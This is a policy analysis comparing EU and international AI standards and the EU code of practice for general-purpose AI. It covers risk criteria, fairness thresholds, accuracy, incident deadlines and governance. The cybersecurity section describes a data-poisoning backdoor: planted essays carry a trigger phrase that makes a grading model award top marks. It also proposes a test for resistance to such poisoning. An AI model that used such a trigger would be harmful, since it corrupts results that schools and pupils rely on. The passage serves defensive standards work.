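The only numerical limits in the draft are the reporting periods in clause 9.5, which come from the AI Act. A provider has two days to report an incident involving critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 for anything else. But even here, the draft doesn't clearly state when the period begins. Suppose a hospital tells a provider on 1 March that a patient has died. On 9 March the provider's engineers decide that their system plausibly contributed, and the provider reports the death on 15 March. The report is late if the ten days began when the provider heard of the death, but on time if they began when the engineers found a link. An assessor can settle the question by checking the Act, which counts from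 when the provider becomes aware of the incident, but the standard could have included this in a few words.

Under the draft, providers "should consider" consulting the people a system affects, which is a recommendation and not a requirement. One example describes consulting workers as "essential" for a system that recruits or manages them, but examples create no requirements, so a company could meet the standard without consulting any workers.

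The standard's legal effect is also narrow. An annex links the draft's clauses to the AI Act's articles on quality management and on monitoring AI systems after sale, and to the duty to keep technical documentation. It links no clause to the articles on accuracy, robustness or human oversight. Meeting the clause on risk management counts towards compliance only if the provider's risk management separately complies with the Act. For these subjects, the draft refers to other standards, most of which are unfinished.

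EN 18286 is still useful because, if a hiring tool goes wrong, an authority can ask for the test plan, see the limit the company chose and find out who was responsible. Knowing this, a company may hesitate to set a limit as lax as 60%.

### ISO/IEC 42001, written without a legal deadline

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. SC 42 wrote it through the ordinary process, and no law depended on its completion. Outside auditors certify an organisation's management system rather than any particular product, so a company could hold a certificate and still sell a poor hiring tool. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic are among the companies that have announced certificates, which is evidence that the standard is used, but not of how widely.

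CEN's draft of EN 18286 has much the same structure as ISO/IEC 42001. An annex to the draft pairs most of its main clauses with one in the international standard, but lists no counterpart for clause 9, which covers deployment, monitoring and incident reports. Objectives must be measurable if practicable under ISO/IEC 42001, and verifiable "as applicable" under the European draft. Under both, the organisation chooses the targets. ISO/IEC 42001 was written without a legal deadline, but its limits are no more measurable than the European draft's.

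The texts are not independent, which weakens this comparison as evidence. Notes in the European draft describe several clauses as modified versions of clauses in ISO/IEC 42001, and one as identical. EN 18286 may be general partly because its drafters started from a general text.

ETUC reports that ISO/IEC 42001 is not intended to become a harmonised standard under the AI Act. The European Commission had already found that the standard's goals did not match the law's. The European draft defines "quality" as meeting the legal requirements that protect health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas under ISO/IEC 42001 an organisation also considers its own aims. For example, a bank using AI to assess loan applications might worry most about lending to people who won't repay, while the AI Act is meant to protect applicants whom the system wrongly turns down.

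According to ETUC, JTC 21 gave a similar reason, the specific European context, when it declined in 2024 to write its risk management and trustworthiness standards jointly with ISO and IEC. CEN and CENELEC nevertheless held an enquiry, which closed in February 2026, on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard. Adoption would not give it a presumption of conformity.

### Acceptable risk without an acceptable level

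According to the scope given by DIN, the draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, requires providers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

The provider first adopts a policy for deciding which risks it will accept, then uses that policy to set criteria. It identifies how its system could cause harm and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. It then reduces the risks and compares the remaining, or residual, risks with its criteria. Finally, it judges all the residual risks together. The draft that CEN put out for comment has several pages on setting the criteria, and annexes on fundamental rights and on what counts as objective evidence. The annexes are informative, so they guide providers but don't bind them.

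JTC 21's approach already appeared in ISO 14971, the established risk management standard for medical devices, which has an almost identical sentence in its scope. The approach works reasonably well for medical devices, partly because other standards set limits for particular hazards, such as how much electric current may leak from a device into a patient. Outside assessors also check many of the riskier devices. By contrast, a company selling hiring software will usually assess itself, and no AI Act standard in preparation sets limits for hiring.

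A committee has a good reason to avoid setting the level: its engineers have no special authority to decide how much unfairness a job applicant should tolerate. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Reasonableness and other principles for deciding how much risk management is enough*, criticised the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, which required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", as unworkable if read narrowly. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis and were more open about the value judgements involved. But if the committee does not set the level, the company selling the system does, and it has even less authority to make that decision.

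### Two companies sell the same hiring system

Suppose two companies, A and B, license the same model for screening job applications and sell it under their own names. Both test it on 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women. The model shortlists 300 of the men and 252 of the women, so a woman's chance of being shortlisted is 84% of a man's. Both companies have already tried the fixes they know of.

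Company A requires its model to select women at a rate at least 80% of men's. It cites the "four-fifths" rule of thumb, which US regulators have long used to flag possible discrimination. The model passes, and A sells it as a tool that rejects applicants automatically.

Company B consulted workers' groups and set its criterion at 90%. The model fails to meet it, so B sells the model only as a tool that sorts applications for a recruiter, who must read every one. B then tests how recruiters use the tool and finds that women's selection rate rises to 93% of men's.

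Both companies set a numerical criterion, gave a reason for it and checked that the residual risk met it, so both comply under the approach described in the draft's scope. An assessor might dislike A's reliance on an American rule, but could not cite a European threshold that A had failed to meet. Discrimination law would still apply, and a rejected applicant could sue.

If 50,000 qualified women a year apply through A's tool, about 2,400 fewer reach the shortlist than if the model had treated them like the men. Even B's stricter criterion would have allowed a shortfall of 1,500. The requirement is testable in that two assessors would agree on whether each company met its own criterion. But they would have to pass A's tool and fail the same tool if B tried to sell it, so a company benefits from setting itself a looser criterion.

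### Why accuracy and robustness have no single test

The AI Act treats other uses besides hiring as high-risk, and a measure that suits hiring may be useless for them. This is the main argument for keeping horizontal standards general, since they apply across all sectors.

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) begins with a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. Suppose 20 of an app's 10,000 users have melanoma. The app that always answers "no melanoma" is right about the other 9,980, so it scores 99.8% without finding any cancer. An app that finds 18 of the 20 cases but wrongly flags 5% of the healthy users scores only 95%. If a standard required 99% accuracy, the useless app would pass and the better one would fail.

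The paper examines four decisions that a developer must make: which metrics to use, how to balance them against one another, which data to measure them on and where to set the pass mark. Each involves a judgement about which errors matter. Plain accuracy, for example, gives a missed cancer and a false alarm the same weight. The Commission's request for standards defines accuracy more broadly, as the system's ability to do the task it was designed for, which is harder to reduce to one score.

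Robustness raises a similar problem. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is not a fixed property of a system. An assessor first has to know what should stay stable. A video filter for children should almost never let a harmful video through, even if it blocks some harmless ones, while a shop may accept false alerts from a system that catches most thieves. The assessor also has to know what the system must withstand. Deliberate attacks matter for a self-driving car but may be irrelevant to a model that forecasts the spread of a virus. Blur or bad weather can affect images, while typos or changes in style can affect text, and each needs a different test.

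The paper still calls for far more detail than JTC 21 has planned. It notes that the Commission requested at least a range of technical options, and sector-specific requirements where appropriate. It proposes general standards for shared terms and principles, and standards for each domain that identify the relevant risks and guide the choice of tests. A public repository would hold benchmarks and new methods, and providers could add to it without waiting for the next edition of a standard.

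JTC 21's original draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, only partly specified what providers must do. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular domains or applications. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected the standard to explain how to select, measure and document metrics, but to leave the hard choices to providers.

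Judging by its project lists, JTC 21 appears to have since divided the subjects. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists Part 2 as a standard on transparency. According to DIN, accuracy is now Part 4 and robustness is Part 5, both with a start date of 4 August 2026. The committee can presumably reuse its earlier drafts, but these two standards formally began only 16 months before the first high-risk duties apply. The scope that StandICT.eu gives for the accuracy standard is still not specific to any sector.

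### Who should set the numbers

Supporters of general standards reply that a fixed threshold would be arbitrary or soon outdated, and that sector standards can set the thresholds instead. Bisconti and Galisai favour this arrangement, in which a clinical standard would use the tests from a general robustness standard and set minimum rates for finding sick patients and clearing healthy ones, while a rail standard would set entirely different limits. Laboratories could use the same tools for both. Bisconti has a stake in this plan, since StandICT.eu lists him as a chair in the work on Part 2.

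The plan is good where somebody will write the second standard. Medicine and rail already have safety committees, laboratories and regulators. ETUC describes the healthcare industry as very active in AI standards, and a proposed document on bias in healthcare AI was up for a vote in early 2026. The more specific standards that JTC 21 is preparing for the AI Act cover technologies (language systems and computer vision) rather than uses such as hiring, education or policing. People affected by those uses, such as rejected applicants or wrongly suspected people, have much less influence over standards than hospitals do.

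A threshold can be useful even if, as critics complain, the exact number is arbitrary. Little separates a limit of 80% from one of 81%, but the same is true of speed limits, and drivers still benefit from knowing what they are. An arbitrary number set in public, after comments, also has advantages over one that each company sets for itself.

A stronger objection is that fixed minimums can become obsolete. If a standard required a pneumonia detector to find 90% of cases and ordinary systems soon found 97%, a provider with a 91% system could still claim the presumption of conformity, and the old minimum would protect a bad product. A committee could raise the number, but European standards take years to revise. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that where nobody knows the right threshold, standards could require providers to release a system in stages and watch for early signs of harm.

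General standards could also specify how to measure unfairness without setting a threshold. Every provider of a hiring tool could have to report selection rates for the same groups, using the same definition of a qualified applicant. Buyers could then see that A and B were selling the same model, and authorities would learn what ordinary systems achieve, which would make a later threshold less arbitrary. This would require agreement on how to choose the test sample, but not on how much unfairness is acceptable.

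The AI Act tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it unclear whether anybody was developing them for this purpose. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, concluded that lawmakers expect the standards to clarify the law, but that neither the law nor the standards are likely to answer the hard questions.

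### How much of the vagueness comes from haste

Some faults in the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 look like the result of haste. One note wrongly refers readers to the data management clause for the results of serious incidents. An annex lists the conformity assessment standard under the data standard's number, and a reference to prEN 18228 has a wrong digit. The missing start date for incident reports may be another slip. An editor could fix all of these quickly, and may have done so before publication.

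The larger gaps are mainly deliberate. JTC 21 stated in the scope of prEN 18228 that it would not set acceptable levels of risk, and a mature medical standard also leaves them out. The project began in April 2024, according to DIN, so the committee had about two years before the enquiry. With another six months, the committee would probably have improved the explanations and examples, but it still would not have had a number for acceptable discrimination.

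Immature science matters too, especially for robustness, where researchers still disagree about what the word means. It is a less convincing explanation for hiring, where calculating a selection rate takes simple arithmetic but no one has decided who should choose the limit.

Deadlines probably had more influence on the order of the work. A committee that has to cover the whole Act quickly will write general standards first, since they apply to every provider, and leave sector standards for later. That is sensible as long as the committee eventually writes them. If the high-risk duties begin in December 2027 with only the general standards in place, providers will get used to choosing their own limits and will have a reason to resist stricter ones.

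### Testability and overlap

Under EN 18286, assessors can test whether a provider has procedures, follows them and keeps records, but they can seldom test whether its systems perform well enough. The same is probably true of prEN 18228, though it requires objective criteria that assessors can measure a system against. It is too early to judge the accuracy and robustness standards, which could still specify common tests.

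EN 18286 overlaps heavily with ISO/IEC 42001, because both cover how AI providers set policies, assign responsibilities, keep records and correct mistakes. It also shares much with ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. The duplication is manageable because the draft allows providers to build the new requirements into an existing system. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse much of its paperwork, but the certificate does not prove that the company meets the AI Act's requirements.

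Overlap could grow as the programme expands. JTC 21 has published 18 documents and has 35 in development, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. Many of these divide the work sensibly. For instance, the data standard is meant to refer to the bias standard instead of repeating it.

Logging is more doubtful. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that Part 1 now covers only logging. ISO and IEC have led the development of a separate logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which ETUC expects to support the same article of the AI Act. One could set the legal minimum and the other the format of the records. Unless the two texts divide the subject in some such way, a provider may have to prove twice that its logs are adequate.

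## AI cybersecurity standards from three bodies

Three standards bodies have each written a text on attacks against AI systems: ETSI's EN 304 223, the CEN and CENELEC draft prEN 18282, and the international standard ISO/IEC 27090. The bodies worked at very different speeds. The shared subject removes one of the usual problems with comparing fast and slow standards, but the texts had different purposes.

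| | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 | ISO/IEC 27090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | ETSI's committee on securing AI | JTC 21 | SC 27, the ISO and IEC subcommittee for information security |
| Start | UK guidelines in 2023, then a UK code of practice | November 2024 | 2022 |
| Main stages | Specification in April 2025, national vote from September to December 2025 | Public enquiry from May 2026 | Draft in April 2025, final draft stage from March 2026 |
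| Status | Published in December 2025 | Publication planned for January 2027 | Published in October 2026 |
| Legal role | Voluntary, with no link to the AI Act | Would give a presumption of conformity once cited | Voluntary guidance |
| Written for | Developers, operators and data custodians of any AI system meant for real use | Mainly providers of high-risk AI systems | Any organisation that develops or uses AI |

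### How the three texts came about

ETSI could move quickly because Britain had already done most of the writing. According to the trade association techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies and on a UK government code of practice. *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, a presentation by the British agency, NCSC, reports that the consultation on the code drew 123 responses and that 80% supported the government's approach. Respondents mainly wanted more guidance on how to apply the code, so the government added an implementation guide.

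ETSI published a specification based on the code in April 2025, then put it to a vote of national standards bodies in a single three-month stage. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) gives the adoption date as 8 December, the day that stage ended, though ETSI announced the standard only in January 2026. The vote seems to have changed little. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reported 72 detailed principles in the April specification. The final standard also has 72, and its two principles on documenting public training data are worded exactly as they were in April.

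Some obvious errors remain in the text. One definition refers to "the voluntary Code", meaning the British one. Another describes "affected entities" as people and technologies that are "not directly affected" by AI systems. A third passage tells developers who share ownership of a model to "securely dispose" of it.

JTC 21 took longer, but its draft also has mistakes. A note in CEN's text says that another standard uses "data manipulation" to mean a data poisoning attack, but that standard is about measuring the size of software and uses the term for any processing of data other than moving it. Read literally, the note would classify ordinary processing, such as sorting a spreadsheet, as an attack. The committee can still correct the draft.

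ISO/IEC 27090 was the slowest. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, a post on a website for security practitioners, criticized the delay, noting that the project began in the year ChatGPT appeared. It attributes ISO's slowness to the effort of getting everyone involved to agree on something worthwhile. The published standard, ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity* (2026), dropped the word "Guidance" from the draft's title, but its scope still says only that it aims to provide information.

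### How an attacker poisons training data

Suppose a company trains a system to mark school essays, using graded essays from public websites. An attacker posts several hundred weak essays that all contain the same odd phrase and have top grades. The system learns to give high marks to essays containing the phrase. Any pupil who knows the phrase can then get a top grade, but an ordinary accuracy test won't detect the problem because the system grades other essays normally.

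All three standards deal with this threat. EN 304 223 is free to read, but CEN and ISO sell theirs. The free sample of prEN 18282 stops partway through the definitions, so the table gives its scope and clause headings. For ISO/IEC 27090, the table relies on the outline in ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*.

| | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 | ISO/IEC 27090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing the threat | "Shall" analyse threats, "should" include poisoning | Clauses on identifying threats and risks | Describes the attack and its consequences |
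| Checking the data | "Shall" apply checks and clean the data | Measures to prevent and detect poisoning | Advice on detection and mitigation |
| Recording sources | "Shall" document where public data came from, "should" give the web address and time | Clauses on documentation | No requirement |
| Testing | "Shall" test for security, with no specific test for poisoning | A clause on "poisoning resistance testing" | No requirement |
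| After an attack | "Shall" have incident and recovery plans | Measures to respond, resolve and control | Advice on mitigation |
| Likely evidence | Source logs, records of checks, plans | Test results, acceptance criteria, technical documentation | None needed |

Danish Standards' *Public Enquiry Seminar* describes prEN 18282 as specifying "requirements and controls", so the standard's main clauses on poisoning presumably use "shall". But the scope adds "where appropriate", which leaves room to argue about what measures a given system needs.

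### Records or resistance

EN 304 223 says that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all", so it concentrates on records. If a company learns that somebody poisoned a website between 3 and 9 March, it can use good logs to check whether it took essays from that site on those days. If it did, it can remove them and retrain.

The weakness is that ETSI only recommends the date, though it could have required it by changing one word. A company could meet the "shall" requirement by naming the website and explaining how it used the essays, but without the date it would not know whether it had copied the site before or after the attack.

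A guide that ETSI (2025) published alongside the specification illustrates good evidence with non-binding examples for a chatbot, a fraud detector, a large language model platform and an openly available model. The platform, for instance, logs which tools collected its data and when, and keeps an audit trail of every public dataset. Contributors to the open model must supply web addresses and times before they can add data.

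Good records do not prove that a system resists poisoning. Resistance requires a test such as this one:

> A laboratory shall add 200 essays containing a secret phrase to a copy of the training data. The provider shall apply its usual checks and train the system on that copy. The laboratory shall then submit 1,000 weak essays with and without the phrase. The system passes if the phrase raises no more than ten grades.

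Two laboratories would probably agree on the result. But the provider has to train the system a second time, which is affordable for a small essay-marking system but too expensive for a very large model. Passing the test also provides little evidence that the system resists subtler attacks, such as one that lowers the grades of pupils who write in a particular dialect.

The CEN draft promises "objective criteria" for judging whether a security measure is good enough, but its contents page suggests they are modest. The clause on poisoning resistance testing shares its starting page with three other headings, and the acceptance criteria share one page with the start of the next chapter. That leaves little room for a detailed protocol or separate limits for each kind of attack. The draft also lets providers use alternative measures when a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if they justify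 them in their documentation. This is reasonable while the science is immature, but two assessors could easily disagree about the justification.

### Following all three

No law requires the essay-marking company to follow any of the three texts. From December 2027, however, the AI Act itself will require the company's high-risk systems to resist attempts to poison their training data. Suppose the company follows all three texts anyway.

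It would start with the guidance in ISO/IEC 27090, which has about a page on each threat. It would then log the source and date of every essay, screen the essays for suspicious patterns and write a recovery plan. For prEN 18282, it would also test the trained system for poisoning and report the results in the technical documentation that the AI Act requires. The same log and test report could serve both European standards, so most of the extra work would be showing which evidence meets which clause.

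EN 304 223 would add several duties that have little to do with poisoning. The company would have to train its staff in AI security, publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and release cryptographic hashes, which let a customer check that nobody has altered the model. A school that runs the system would also have duties, such as testing it before use and keeping logs, whereas prEN 18282 is mainly for the company that sells the system.

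The definitions of data poisoning also differ. Suppose the system looks up model answers in a database while grading, and an attacker corrupts the database. The CEN draft counts this as data poisoning, but EN 304 223 limits the term to training data. The company would have to use the wider definition to be safe.

### Where the texts really overlap

ISO/IEC 27090 sets no requirements, so by the strict measure it overlaps with neither European text. Its relationship with prEN 18282 is closer to a division of labour. JTC 21 took at least two definitions, data poisoning and model theft, from the ISO/IEC draft and adapted them for a standard that supports a law.

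The two European texts overlap, at least for a developer that sells a high-risk system. Judging by its headings and scope, prEN 18282 covers the same topics as five of the 13 principles in EN 304 223 (designing systems to withstand attacks, assessing threats, identifying what needs protection, documentation and testing). Another four principles partly overlap with the draft or may do so (supply chains, information for users, updates and monitoring). The other four (staff training, human oversight, infrastructure and disposal) have no clear counterpart among the draft's requirements. JTC 21 deliberately left out conventional computer security and human oversight, which other standards cover.

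There is no overlap for a shop's recommendation system, which is not high-risk. The shop could apply prEN 18282 voluntarily but would have little reason to.

A mapping like the one in EN 18031, the radio equipment standard, would reduce the work caused by the duplication. ETSI (2025) compared the AI Act with its own work article by article, but did so a year before prEN 18282 went to enquiry. ETSI suggests in one place that its documents may meet the Act's article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but in another says only that metrics for these are "gaining interest". The NCSC listed mappings among its future projects. No clause-by-clause comparison of the two European texts seems to be public yet.

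### Rivalry and pace

One explanation for the overlap is that separate bodies will duplicate each other's work at any speed. The British government, which sponsored ETSI's work, wanted an international baseline for all AI, while the European Commission, which sponsored JTC 21's, wanted a standard for its own law. Even if ETSI had spent four years on its text, Europe would still have two standards on AI security.

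ETSI and JTC 21 also had the means to coordinate. An agreement let their experts attend each other's meetings, and ETSI said that JTC 21 was free to cite its documents. ETSI's specification was public for more than a year before prEN 18282 went to enquiry, but the two documents were not merged, and compliance with the draft does not depend on any other document.

ETSI has since moved into conformity assessment, a second subject on JTC 21's list. CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment* reports that in January 2026 ETSI published a framework for checking AI systems that change over time, intended to support compliance with the AI Act. JTC 21 is developing its own conformity assessment standard.

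Rivalry does not explain all duplication, because JTC 21 may duplicate work on logging within its own programme, and the three parts of EN 18031 overlap although one committee wrote them. Pace may also have had an indirect effect, since JTC 21 was already late and had little time to negotiate a joint text with another body. The case supports the rivalry explanation, but with one clear overlap among three texts, it can't rule out a smaller effect from haste.

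### Why several standards can be useful

Early guidance is especially valuable against data poisoning, because a company that waits for prEN 18282 before logging its data sources may have already trained its system on data it can no longer trace. If it started logging when ETSI's specification appeared in April 2025, it will have the records if someone reports an attack in 2027. This is a good argument for publishing an imperfect text quickly, provided that later texts build on it.

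The texts also suit different users. A charity that wants to understand the risks of a chatbot needs an explanation more than a conformity assessment. Cost matters too. ETSI provides its standards for free, while DIN charges 149.80 euros for prEN 18282 and charged 233.60 euros for the final draft of ISO/IEC 27090.

Competition between bodies could improve the standards if committees copy each other's best ideas, but it also lets companies choose the least demanding one. Buyers may not notice, because EN 304 223 is a European Standard and its name looks like that of a harmonised one. EN 304 223 sets no performance limits, so it cannot justify the "full confidence" that the committee's chair said organisations could have in AI systems that are secure by design (ETSI, 2026).

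### Drafting time, testability, overlap and use

ETSI took eight months to turn its specification into a European Standard, but the standard came about two years after the British and American guidelines. JTC 21 has spent 25 months on prEN 18282, or 43 counting from the Commission's first request. ISO/IEC 27090 took between 46 and 57 months, depending on when in 2022 the work began.

Of the 72 provisions in EN 304 223, 49 contain a "shall" and the other 23 are recommendations. An assessor can easily check whether a company has published a vulnerability policy or documented its public data. It is much harder to judge whether a system can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", which the standard also requires without specifying which attacks or how often. ETSI has a separate document on assessing conformance. Its earlier security standard for consumer devices also has a companion test specification.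 Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency found that this specification made results comparable.

The slowest of the three texts is also the least testable, because its committee chose to write guidance. prEN 18282 could become the most testable if its acceptance criteria are as objective as its scope describes. Only the two European texts clearly overlap.

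There is little evidence that any of them is being used. Estonia and Slovenia have adopted EN 304 223 as a national standard, but national bodies had to do so by a date ETSI set. Use of EN 304 223 outside Europe is plausible. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* notes that Australian government agencies belong to ETSI and that Australia based its mandatory rules for smart devices on ETSI's consumer standard. ISO/IEC 27090 has been out for only seven weeks, and companies can't yet rely on prEN 18282.

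## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act also regulates general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, when the standards for high-risk systems were still unfinished and no harmonised standard for general-purpose models existed. In place of a standard, the EU used a code of practice that independent experts wrote in about nine months.

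Every provider of a general-purpose model has documentation and copyright duties. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. A model is normally in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to providers of these models. Its chairs assumed there would be 5 to 15 such providers, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

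### A bridge to standards that do not exist yet

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) describes the Code as a bridge until harmonised standards arrive. Those standards could not have been ready in time, because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI began a year after the Act entered into force, and harmonised standards took an average of six years from request to citation.

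The Code has a weaker legal effect than a harmonised standard. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but only a cited harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, still expects signatories to face less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

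| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | A public consultation closes with 427 submissions |
| October 2024 | Drafting begins |
| November 2024 | First draft, which receives 354 responses |
| December 2024 | Second draft, which receives 336 responses |
| March 2025 | Third draft |
| 2 May 2025 | The Act's deadline for the final text |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 2 August 2025 | Providers' duties begin |
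| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply |

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code. It selected them partly for their independence, including having no financial interest in the outcome. Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, put the number of participants at nearly 1,000. They could comment and attend meetings, but the chairs decided on the text.

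This avoided the kind of deadlock that Farrell and Simcoe modelled, because no company could block the Code by holding out. But companies still had influence, because the Code is voluntary and would have achieved little if the largest developers had refused to sign it.

### What the drafters added and dropped

The first draft outlined a code with three levels of detail: measures, sub-measures, and key performance indicators (KPIs) for checking whether a company had complied. Measures could be general, but the chairs wanted sub-measures and KPIs to be specific. Most of the KPIs were missing from that draft, which the chairs attributed to "insufficient time" to prepare detailed proposals.

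Four months later, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the KPIs and said not to expect them in the final version. The chairs said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. Companies would have to tell the AI Office more about what they did, but the Code would contain fewer agreed measures of whether that was enough.

Protection for whistleblowers also became looser. It had its own measure in the first draft, but Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' final chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), lists not retaliating against whistleblowers as one of seven examples of a "healthy risk culture". Companies must promote such a culture, but the Code does not say they must meet every example. EU law already protects many whistleblowers, so the drafters may have wanted to avoid repeating it.

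The rules on incidents are much more precise. The Act tells providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code turns this into deadlines:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm, such as damage to health or property

Each period begins when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 did not make the starting point clear, although JTC 21 had far longer to write it. However, the Code allows exceptions in "exceptional circumstances", and assessors might disagree about whether a breach was serious.

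The treatment of fundamental rights changed twice. The third draft let providers decide whether to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and lawmakers who had negotiated the Act objected. The final text requires providers to consider these risks when they identify possible risks from their models. But it names only four risks that every provider must treat as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. A provider could consider discrimination, conclude that its model creates no systemic risk of it, and do nothing further about it. In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, Partnership on AI, which took part in the drafting, nevertheless welcomed the wider range of risks in the final text.

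### Deadline or lobbying

The deadline explains why the first draft had so few KPIs, according to the chairs themselves. It explains their absence from the final text less well, because the chairs dropped KPIs in March and then finished the Code almost ten weeks late without restoring them. Lack of time may still have influenced the March decision, since consulting hundreds of people on a long list of indicators would have taken months.

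Companies had a motive and opportunities to oppose KPIs. The chairs held workshops specifically for providers, and IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reported industry complaints that the Code was a burden. This does not show that companies got the KPIs removed, as the chairs may have decided that any indicator they chose in 2025 would soon be out of date.

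Time pressure is a poor explanation for moving whistleblower protection into a list of examples, since leaving the measure in place would have been quicker. Pressure from lawmakers probably made the text stricter on fundamental rights, and the missed deadline gave the chairs more time to respond to it. Lobbying therefore seems to have weakened some parts of the Code and strengthened others, but it is hard to say more without a record of who asked for each change.

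### Who is responsible for systemic risk

Measure 8.1 requires a company to define who manages systemic risk at every level of the organisation. A company is presumed to satisfy the measure if it follows four specified arrangements, "as appropriate" for its risks. This presumption applies only to Measure 8.1 and is separate from the presumption of conformity. The wording leaves some questions open for each arrangement.

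| Responsibility | Who should have it | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or another "suitable independent body" | How independent the other body must be |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, with managers under them | Which executives count as part of the "management body" |
| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products | Whether this person may report to someone who does |
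| Assurance | Someone such as the head of internal audit, who reports to the board | When the company also needs outside assurance |

Suppose an American company has a risk committee on its board, a head of research who owns the risks, and an internal auditor. Its vice-president for safety monitors the risks and reports to the head of research.

The first two arrangements and the last look fine, but the vice-president may not qualify. She does not run research, but her boss does, and he could cut her budget if she objected to a release. The Code also requires her to belong to the management body "in its executive function". It defines a management body as a corporate organ appointed under national law, which suits European companies better than American ones. An assessor might count only the directors and the chief executive, or might accept her because the Code gives a vice-president for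 the safety framework as an example. If she does not qualify, the company loses the safe option, but it can still argue that its arrangements are clear and suit its structure.

On 28 October 2026, more than 15 months after the Code, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret these rules. It covers Measure 8.1 and the two measures that follow it, on resources and risk culture, but concentrates on 8.1 because "the need for clarification is greatest here". The report analyses the wording, context and purpose of each measure and compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It recommends what companies should do first under each measure and gives a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

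Requests for clarification are a poor guide to which rules are vague. Measure 8.1 is by far the most detailed of the three measures, but a company can clearly fail to appoint an independent risk officer, so its lawyers want to know exactly who qualifies. The measure on culture is much vaguer and calls for a "reasoned and balanced approach" to risk. Fewer people will ask what that means, because it is hard to fail a requirement to be balanced.

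The checklist should help assessors reach the same verdict on Measure 8.1, but it came two months after the AI Office started questioning companies, and a research report presumably does not bind the AI Office or a court. Another month of drafting might have produced an American example or a rule about reporting lines. Haste is a plausible reason for their absence, since neither required new science.

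### Who signed and what their frameworks show

By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

Signatories have to write a safety and security framework explaining how they assess risks and decide whether to release a model. They choose their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. Assessors therefore judge a company largely by limits it set itself, as under the draft risk management standard, prEN 18228.

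In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, compared published frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the Code's measures on release decisions, responsibilities and resources. The comparison is more useful as a baseline than as evidence of the Code's effect, because the OpenAI and Anthropic versions dated from April and May 2025, before the final text, and Meta's came out four days after it.

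Public frameworks are also incomplete evidence of compliance. The AI Office gets the unredacted version, but the public gets only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A company could have a better framework than the one it publishes, or it could publish a good one and fail to follow it.

METR, which evaluates AI models, tried to write an example framework from the Code and marked each requirement it had to interpret (METR, 2025). One was the basic instruction to include a "high-level description" of the company's processes. If METR had to interpret that, companies will probably interpret it differently from one another. CSET nonetheless judged that the chapter goes far beyond industry practice at the time, so even a vague requirement may have raised the minimum standard.

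### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. These powers enforce the Act, so they apply whether or not a company signed the Code.

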